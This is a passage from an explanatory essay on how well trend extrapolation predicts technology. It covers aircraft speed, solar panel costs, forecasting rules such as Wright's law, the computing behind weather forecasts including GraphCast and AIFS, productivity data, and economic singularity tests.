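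Manufacturing contributed the remaining factor of 2.5 in ten years, or less than 10 percent a year. If the next decade brings the same gain from manufacturing, and GPUs also move to 4-bit numbers and shed their remaining overhead, a GPU will become between 6 and 12 times as fast. Larger packages would add to this, with corresponding increases in price and power use. Another thousandfold gain per chip would therefore require a further factor of about 80 to 170 from improvements that are not on Dally's list. Such improvements may come, since few people in 2012 would have listed matrix instructions, but nobody can predict when from the past trend.

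## Aircraft speed, solar panels and the record of trend extrapolation

Some technologies have longer records than computer chips, and some of their trends have already ended. The top speed of aircraft rose from about 30 miles per hour in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Forecasters extended the curve while it was still rising, but the rise later ended. Solar panel costs, by contrast, kept falling when most experts expected the decline to slow. Two cases are too few to show how far to trust exponential trends in general, but researchers have also run thousands of test forecasts on the past prices of dozens of technologies.

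### The speed curves of the 1950s

In 1953, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the highest speeds people had reached over time, hoping to persuade the Air Force that space flight was near. They predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape the Earth's gravity shortly afterwards. This account comes from *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), by G. Harry Stine, a former rocket engineer and science fiction writer. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe flew past the Moon and escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959. Stine wrote after these events, so his account may make the prediction sound more precise than it was.

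An ordinary exponential would have given a much later date. Aircraft speed grew from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to about 1,320 in 1952, which is about 8% a year, or a doubling every nine years. At that rate, aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 17,500 miles per hour, around 1985. The Air Force's curve covered runners, horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets, and it became steeper with each new vehicle. Stine explained that each kind of vehicle improves quickly and then levels off at its practical limit, after which a vehicle based on a new concept takes over. He saw that aircraft speed was already levelling off.

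For a few years, the curve was more accurate than the experts' forecasts. According to the introduction to Stine's essay, the director of a leading planetarium predicted shortly after Sputnik that people would first go into space by 1968 and reach the Moon around 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions at the start of 1958 and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine's essay predicted a crewed orbit for 1961, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth that year. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

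Stine then extended the same curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He admitted that he had no idea how, and inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming. In fact, the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles per hour in 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since. Stine's other curves implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

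Stine's curve reaches infinite speed because it bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Such a formula must fail before the date when it reaches infinity, but the data used to fit it do not show how long before.

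### Why airliners stayed below the speed of sound

The speed of airliners levelled off even earlier. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles per hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 600, an increase of about 5 percent a year. If that growth had continued, airliners would now fly at nearly 18,000 miles per hour, slightly above orbital speed, but a Boeing 787 cruises at about 560.

Engineers could build much faster aircraft. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 4,520 miles per hour in 1967, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But near the speed of sound, shock waves form and drag rises steeply. In level flight, an aircraft's lift equals its weight and its thrust equals its drag, so

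thrust = weight ÷ (lift/drag).

The ratio of lift to drag was about 17 for a Boeing 747 and about 7 for Concorde at full speed. Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne, and 2.4 times as much useful energy to move each tonne a mile. Its engines were very efficient at high speed, which partly made up for this, but it still burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many people.

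Noise limited the routes where an airline could earn this money back. People on the ground hear a supersonic aircraft's shock wave as a boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. (President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban in 2025.) Only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

Passengers also gain less from each further increase in speed. On a 3,500-mile flight, going from 300 to 600 miles per hour saves almost six hours. The next doubling saves about three hours and the one after that about an hour and a half, while the time spent getting to the airport and through it stays the same. Even if speed had kept growing exponentially, each doubling would have been worth less to passengers and used more fuel. A chart of airliner speeds up to 1958 contains no information about drag, noise or the value of an hour saved, so nobody could have predicted the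 levelling off from the chart alone.

### A ceiling that early data cannot reveal

The usual formula for growth that levels off is the logistic curve. Let E be the pure exponential, E = start × g^t, and L the ceiling. The logistic curve is then

y = E / (1 + E/L).

While E is small compared with L, the denominator is close to 1 and y is almost the same as E. When E is much larger than L, y is close to L. Rearranging the formula gives

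y/E = 1 − y/L.

The left side is the actual level divided by the exponential forecast, and y/L is the share of the ceiling already reached. The shortfall from the forecast, as a share of the forecast, therefore equals y/L. A technology at 1 percent of its ceiling is only 1 percent below the forecast, and one at half its ceiling is 50 percent below. The growth rate falls by the same share.

Two hypothetical technologies both start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one has a ceiling of a thousand and the other a million.

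| Year | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After ten years, the two technologies differ by 3 percent, which is less than the error in most measurements of technical progress. Twenty years later, they differ by a factor of more than 30. If errors in the data hide any shortfall under 10 percent, the slowdown becomes visible only when the technology has reached a tenth of its ceiling. From that point, it will reach half the ceiling in just over six years and can never grow more than tenfold.

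The same calculation shows why a critic cannot use the data to predict when growth will end. If the measurements rule out a shortfall of more than 1 percent, they show only that the ceiling is at least a hundred times the present level. A technology that doubles every two years would be halfway to a ceiling of exactly a hundred times the present level in about 13 years, and halfway to a ceiling of a million times that level in 40 years. The data fit both dates equally well, and they also fit growth that never ends.

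Evidence about a ceiling therefore has to come from outside the growth curve, such as the physics of drag or what customers will pay. Even with such evidence, growth may not level off along a logistic curve. The TOP500's trend switched to a slower exponential after 2008, and processor clock speeds stopped rising within a few years.

### Solar panels and the experts

According to Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less. From 1980 on, the price fell by an average of about 10 percent a year.

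Nevertheless, the models that governments and agencies use for energy planning had systematically overestimated the cost of renewable technologies, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, by Way and colleagues (2022). Their projections for 2010 to 2020 had solar costs falling by 2.6 percent a year on average, but the actual fall was about 15 percent a year. Over the decade, those rates compound to falls of 23 percent and 80 percent. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

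Social pressure may be part of the reason. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in price within ten years, even though solar prices had fallen that much. He also warned that prices could reach a floor. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the main raw material, had become much more expensive.

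Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of experts with trend extrapolation in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' past estimates and ranges for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. They compared these with forecasts from the same starting years by two simple models, one based on time and the other on how much of the technology had been deployed. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to those costs. The experts' ranges were generally too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, describe such overconfidence as a common finding in reviews of past forecasts.

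But the models were also too pessimistic about almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. The six technologies are therefore not six independent tests. One of the researchers, Laura Diaz Anadon, said in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the analysis covered one period and technologies whose costs were correlated.

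Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Asking experts a different question may help. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), researchers asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be customized for its site. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies of that type. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs.

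### Six rules tested on 62 technologies

Solar power is a famous success for trend extrapolation, so a forecaster who learns only from it will trust trends too much. A fairer test applies the same rule to many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, and compared six forecasting rules from the research literature. In the table, a, b and c are numbers the forecaster fits to each technology.

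| Rule | Cost depends on | Formula for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, generalized | Time t | a × e^(−bt) |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production x | a × x^(−b) |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production one year earlier | a × x^(−b) |
| Goddard | Annual production q | a × q^(−b) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | a × q^(−b) × x^(−c) |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | a × e^(−bt) × x^(−c) |

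In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubles, a relationship now known as Wright's law. One common explanation is that manufacturers learn by producing. Under Goddard's rule, costs fall because of economies of scale instead, so they depend on annual rather than cumulative production.

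Nagy and colleagues tested the rules by hindcasting, which means forecasting a past year using only data from before it. For each technology and every possible starting year, they fitted each rule to the earlier data, forecast every later year in the series and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. For the rules that use production, they used the target year's actual production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

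Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalized Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short range, and the rule by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long range. Nordhaus's rule matched past data well but forecast so badly that it was left out of the final ranking. It attributes falling costs to both time and cumulative production, which usually rise together, so the data cannot show how much of the fall is due to each. The fitted split between them is therefore almost random, and the forecast goes wrong as soon as they stop rising together.

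The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between the rules, so accuracy depended more on the product than on the rule used. The price of beer, for example, was easy to forecast compared with that of a volatile product. Errors also grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. For solar electricity on houses, the forecast from data up to 2009 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

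### A random walk and its forecast band

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the past data and extended it. If a price had recently risen above its line, their method expected it to drop back at once. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest price instead, and treated progress as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. The price falls by about 10 percent in an average year, but shocks make it rise in about one year out of four. Each shock has a permanent effect because the next year's change starts from the previous year's price.

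The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift. If the estimate rests on m yearly changes, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which add a variance of K² each year, or K²τ over τ years. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The drift is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m. At longer horizons, most of the forecast variance comes from error in the estimated drift. Using a long series reduces this error less than one might hope, because the estimate depends only on the first and last prices in the window.

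For the solar forecast from 2013 to 2030, τ = 17 and m = 33, so the bracket is 17 + 8.8 = 25.8. Its square root, 5.08, times K gives a standard deviation of 0.76. The middle forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. Two standard deviations are a factor of 4.6 in either direction, so the band runs from about $0.03 to $0.69.

That band is too narrow. In the data, a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to precede another of the same kind, so forecast errors grow faster than they would if the shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a share θ of each shock into the next year. With their preferred value of 0.63, the variance nearly doubles, and the band for 2030 widens to between $0.02 and $1.18. The chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 rises from about 1 percent to 5 percent.

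They tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts that each used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own K so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and memory chips. The pooled errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, almost exactly as the corrected formula predicts. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but at the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast.

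This is strong evidence that the width of a forecast band can be estimated, but Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they averaged the values estimated from the separate price series, they got 0.25, and the test rejected a model with that value. They also think θ probably does differ between technologies.

Technologies that improved quickly were rarely predictable. The table applies the simpler formula, which leaves out the correction for carried-over shocks, to ten-year forecasts for four of the paper's technologies.

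| Technology | μ | K | Middle forecast: cheaper by a factor of | Range, two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, United States | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.9 to 8 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148 | 27 to 820 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90 | 6 to 1,360 |

Even with more than 35 years of data, the high end of a ten-year forecast for memory chip prices is thus more than 200 times the low end. A plan can safely rely on the direction of the trend, but not on a particular price in a particular year.

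Wide bands also explain why this method's forecasts are rarely shown to be wrong. Using the solar figures with the correction, one standard deviation over ten years is 0.73. The fall of 15 percent a year that surprised the energy modellers is 0.9 standard deviations below the trend, and their average projection of 2.6 percent a year is 1.0 above it. (The comparison is rough, because the drift was estimated partly from the same years.) A forecaster using this band in 2010 would have been right to call both the modellers' projection and the much larger fall possible.

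### Time or cumulative production

Moore's law and Wright's law have different policy implications. If the cost of solar panels falls with time, as in Moore's law, a government can wait for them to become cheap, but if it falls with cumulative production, as in Wright's law, the government can make them cheap sooner by buying them now.

Yet the two rules make nearly the same forecasts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared them on 51 technologies and found that when one rule was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts to compare there.

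The economist Devendra Sahal had explained the similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, and cost depends on it with an exponent ω, then cost changes exponentially with time at the rate

μ = ω × r.

For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimated an ω of −0.380, which means each doubling of cumulative production made panels 23 percent cheaper. They estimated an r of 0.318, which means cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. Multiplying ω by r gives −0.121, the same as the drift they measured directly from the prices.

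Annual production is often erratic, but cumulative production is smooth because each year adds only a little to a large total. When production grows by about 10 percent a year, the yearly growth rate of the total has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of annual production. If the total grows as a smooth exponential, its logarithm rises in a straight line with time, so we cannot use most price histories to tell the two rules apart.

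Extrapolation by time and Wright's law would give different forecasts if growth in production changed. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, for example, extrapolation by time would still put the price after ten years at 30 percent of its starting level, while Wright's law would put it at 55 percent. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with irregular production to run this test. Lafond and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. One found Wright's law vastly better than extrapolation by time, while another found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

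A close fit also doesn't prove that production lowers costs. Lower prices lead people to buy more, which raises production, and research spending may drive both prices and production. Forecasters who assume that production does lower costs still have to decide which producers learn from each other. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, and finds that forecasts with the same learning rate differ materially depending on how far experience spreads between designs and regions.

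Trend extrapolation is now applied to space flight, where costs have kept falling long after speeds stopped rising. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law almost perfectly. It projects a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040, if the payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year, its average since 2010. Costs also began to fall faster with each doubling in 2010, so the forecast for 2040 depends on that faster pace lasting as long again.

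### What the backtests leave out

The technologies in these tests are not a fair sample. Nagy and colleagues took whatever data they could find, and Lafond and colleagues point out that much of the database comes from studies of experience curves, by researchers who had reason to pick products that were getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 without a statistically significant fall in cost, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear power. A forecaster cannot yet apply that test to a new technology. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both appeared in the late 1950s, but solar panels became 2,330 times cheaper while nuclear electricity became two to three times more expensive.

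Nearly three quarters of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil crisis of 1973, which raised the price of the industry's main raw material. The database therefore leaves out one of the most likely breaks in those trends. The measured errors include breaks that occurred within a series, but nobody knows whether breaks will be as rare in future.

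Many of the series also cover fewer than 20 years. The main tests stop at 20 years ahead, so they give little support for extending a trend to 40. Over longer periods, an exponential may be the wrong curve. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and conclude that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation only over short ones.

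All these forecasts are about cost per unit, the kind of quantity most likely to keep improving smoothly, because a manufacturer can usually find a way to make the same thing a little more cheaply. Speed, size and temperature run into physical limits more abruptly, and the database has no series like the speed of aircraft. The data can also miss changes in the unit itself, since a television from 1950 and one from 1970 count as the same product regardless of picture quality.

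A fall in cost is also a poor guide to how much people will use a technology, and an even poorer one to its effects on society. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy as well as the fall in its price, and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and that they had no good error estimate for the production forecast. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Solar power had grown much faster than official forecasts but was still far below the extrapolated share, because panels also need land, grid connections, storage and buyers.

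## What more computing bought in weather forecasting and in productivity

Solar panels became cheaper much faster than they changed the world's energy supply, and computing power can similarly grow faster than the results people want from it improve. Weather forecasting offers a way to measure this gap, because forecasters have used electronic computers since 1950 and check every forecast against the weather that followed.

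### A hundred times the computing for one more day

A numerical forecast starts from an estimate of wind, pressure, temperature and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. A computer uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from that new state until the forecast covers several days. Approximate formulas represent anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud.

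Forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power, in FLOP/s, had grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, so each extra day came with about a hundred times as much computing power.

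Science and observations improved at the same time as computing and also contributed to those extra days, and Bauer and colleagues consider it difficult to separate the contributions. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, for example, caught up with northern ones around 1999, when forecasters learned to make good use of satellite data. A lack of measurements can limit a forecast however fast the computer is. A six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 went badly wrong, and the error probably began over the eastern tropical Pacific, where few instruments measure the wind. In a second run of the forecast that kept this region close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

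### Finer grids and growing errors

Halving the horizontal spacing of the grid gives four times as many columns of air to calculate. The time step usually has to be halved too, because the calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance crosses too much of a cell in one step. Together, these changes require eight times as much computation. Halving the vertical spacing as well raises this to 16 times, according to Xue, Droegemeier and Weber (2007), though they add that the actual increase is smaller because models already have closely spaced layers.

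*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) narrowed its grid spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. The spacing halved about every eight years, which multiplied the computation required by between 13,000 and 300,000. At the rate Bauer and colleagues give, computing power grew about 25-million-fold over those 37 years. That left a factor of roughly 85 to 2,000 for other improvements, such as simulating more processes and fitting the starting state to more observations. Forecasters also began to run ensembles, sets of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, which show how uncertain a forecast is.

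A finer grid brings only a modest gain because errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If T is the time in which an error doubles, then

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/T).

A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some limit, so

useful length = T × log₂(limit ÷ starting error).

Halving the starting error therefore adds T days, however long the forecast was already useful. Experiments with very fine global models suggest that a tenfold smaller starting error would add up to five days, which corresponds to a T of 1.5 days. At that rate, a forecast that is useful until its error reaches 100 times the starting error lasts ten days. Cutting the starting error tenfold extends this to 15 days, and another tenfold cut extends it to 20.

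The real atmosphere allows smaller gains, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. Edward Lorenz's 1969 work on this problem led meteorologists to expect that forecasts could be skilful only about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) contests that limit. It used a machine-learned weather model to adjust the starting states of past forecasts, and obtained skilful results at least 33 days ahead. The adjustment required knowing the later weather, so the result shows that good starting states exist but doesn't give forecasters a way to find them in time. The gain was also smaller when a different model used the same starting states, so part of it probably came from compensating for flaws in the first model.

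### Exponential computing for steady gains

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four other fields. They collected records of results and of computing power, and fitted a line of the form

result = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

in which b is the gain from ten times as much computing. They took the share of the variation in results that the line explains as a measure of how much computing had mattered.

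| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Chess programs | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate up by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

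In every field, steady gains needed exponentially more computing. The American weather service increased its computing power by about 51 percent a year, while the error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell by about 1.5 percent a year, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. In chess, computing needs grow exponentially because each additional move ahead multiplies the number of positions to evaluate. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million.

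The percentages in the third column are less reliable than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will fit each other well, even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues reply that the causal evidence comes from experiments. Weather services let a test forecast run for longer than a real one could, and use the improvement to justify buying a faster machine. These experiments show that computing helps, but not that it was responsible for 94 percent of the progress. Thompson and colleagues also say that their measure implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use the computing. They cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with far more computing power.

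The oil result is the weakest. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by about 228 percentage points. The fitted success rate stays plausible only because Thompson and colleagues also estimate that success at a fixed level of computing fell by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period, as the easy oil ran out. Data from one company cannot reliably separate two such large, opposing trends. Thompson and colleagues left out three other companies because the data were too sparse or erratic.

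Whether a gain counts as steady also depends on the unit. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with 400 points corresponding to tenfold odds of winning, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by about four. As computing grows exponentially, a chess program's rating rises steadily, but its odds of winning grow exponentially. If each tenfold increase in computing kept cutting the three-day temperature error by 0.33°F, nine more would bring the error to zero. That is impossible because small errors grow over the course of a forecast, so the improvement must slow before then.

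Buyers could afford tenfold increases in computing while Moore's law kept making it cheaper. If prices stop falling, each further improvement of a third of a degree will cost ten times as much as the one before, so Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow.

### Better forecasts from much less computing

Months after they published that expectation, weather forecasting improved in a way they could not have predicted from their fitted line. Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. It has no equations of motion. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained it on 39 years of past weather. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, while ECMWF's physical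 model took around an hour on a supercomputer.

Lam and colleagues compared the two models on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 90 percent of them. The comparison left out rainfall because the reference data for it were unreliable. It also used squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of strength 5 for both towns has a total squared error of 50. A forecast of strength 10 for one town has an error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore blurs its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. To check for this effect, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts optimally, and GraphCast still had the smaller error on 88 percent of the combinations.

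ECMWF followed with its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which went into regular service in February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), it uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physical model. ECMWF added an ensemble version of 51 forecasts in July 2025. It added wave and snow-cover forecasts in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physical model's. For rainfall, AIFS can forecast between half a day and a full day further ahead with the same accuracy. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. Its grid is also about three times as coarse, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physical model "indispensable" for fine detail.

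At the old pace of one day per decade, the rainfall gain would have taken five to ten years and 10 to 100 times as much computing. Anyone who extrapolated from the past relationship between computing and accuracy would therefore have been too pessimistic. That relationship held for one method and did not show what another could do with the same machines or cheaper ones.

Training also uses energy, however. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, as much chip time as making more than a million forecasts. If GraphCast's forecasts save energy at the same rate as those of AIFS, its training used only as much energy as the physical model uses in about a year at four forecasts a day.

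The training data were a much larger contribution. GraphCast learned from ERA5, an archive that ECMWF produced by running a 2016 version of its physical model through past decades and correcting it with observations in 12-hour windows. Without the physical model, GraphCast would have had only scattered measurements to learn from instead of a complete record of the atmosphere. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most learned models also depend on physical models for each new forecast's starting state.

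This dependence caused trouble after ECMWF upgraded the physical model. AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) nicknamed "rain pox". The upgrade had changed the soil moisture in the starting state, and AIFS had learned to predict rain from wet soil as well as the reverse. ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained AIFS to give soil moisture less weight. Its researchers are also developing a system that forecasts directly from observations, and *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes their progress. If the system succeeds, learned forecasts will depend much less on physical models.

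### Computers and the productivity statistics

Better forecasts save lives and money. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to Americans, a tiny part of the American economy. Economists have two long records for studying the separate question of whether all uses of computing together have transformed the economy.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared the cost of a standard set of calculations across different periods, starting with clerks who worked by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Output per person in the United States rose less than thirtyfold over roughly the same period.

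In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s. Growth rose to about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell back to around 1.5 percent. Computing became cheaper throughout, so a forecaster could not have predicted from its price alone when productivity growth would speed up or slow down.

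Simple accounting explains much of why productivity grows so much more slowly than computing power. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of total costs multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers make up 1 percent of costs and the amount of computing grows by 40 percent a year, they add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which is substantial for one technology but far below 40 percent. Thompson and colleagues cite research that attributes more than a third of all American productivity growth since 1974 to information technology.

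### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Cheap computing could still transform the economy if it could replace other inputs. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), first circulated in 2015, examines this possibility. A singularity here means a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether one occurs depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital, including computers, can replace labour.

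The standard formula for output is

output = [0.3 × K^ρ + 0.7 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here L is labour, K is capital multiplied by its productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With these weights, capital earns 30 percent of income at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^0.3 × L^0.7. Suppose L stays constant while K grows a millionfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in output | Capital's final share of income |
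|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | Almost nothing |
| 1 | 63-fold | 30% |
| 1.25 | About 4,800-fold | 87% |

If the elasticity is below 1, people remain a bottleneck, and even unlimited computing cannot raise output above a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, that ceiling is 1.43 times the starting output. If the elasticity is above 1, capital gradually takes over the work. Growth of 10 percent a year in K at first adds about 3 percent a year to output, but almost 9 percent once capital earns 87 percent of income. Output growth therefore accelerates even though technology improves no faster than before. In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a simulation of this kind from Nordhaus's paper, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital's productivity rising by 10 percent a year.

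Nordhaus derived signs that should appear in economic data as a singularity approaches. For example, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise towards 100 percent, but productivity growth was slowing. Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of the six predictions in the 2015 version of the paper. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, gives his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

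These tests would detect a gradual takeover well in advance. They would give little warning if machines that had mostly assisted people became able to replace them within a few years, because the elasticity would have changed and past data reflect only its old value.

Studies of recent AI also find small effects so far. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on pay or hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity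 by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Both studies mostly describe tools that have since improved a great deal.

### Slow diffusion or explosive growth

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect such small effects. A new method first has to become a reliable product, then people have to learn to use it, and finally organisations and laws have to change around it. Better AI speeds up only some of these steps. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work instead of just replacing the steam engine.

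In risky work, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an American hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Like the weather model that inferred rain from wet soil, it had learned a pattern that was useless for prediction, and people discovered this only by using it. However capable the next model is, people can learn about such flaws only as fast as they gain experience using it.

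ECMWF put a learned model into service little more than two years after GraphCast appeared. Few hospitals or law firms could adopt one the same way, because weather forecasting is unusually easy to change. Forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right, and ECMWF could run the new model beside the old one and send users the same kinds of forecast as before.

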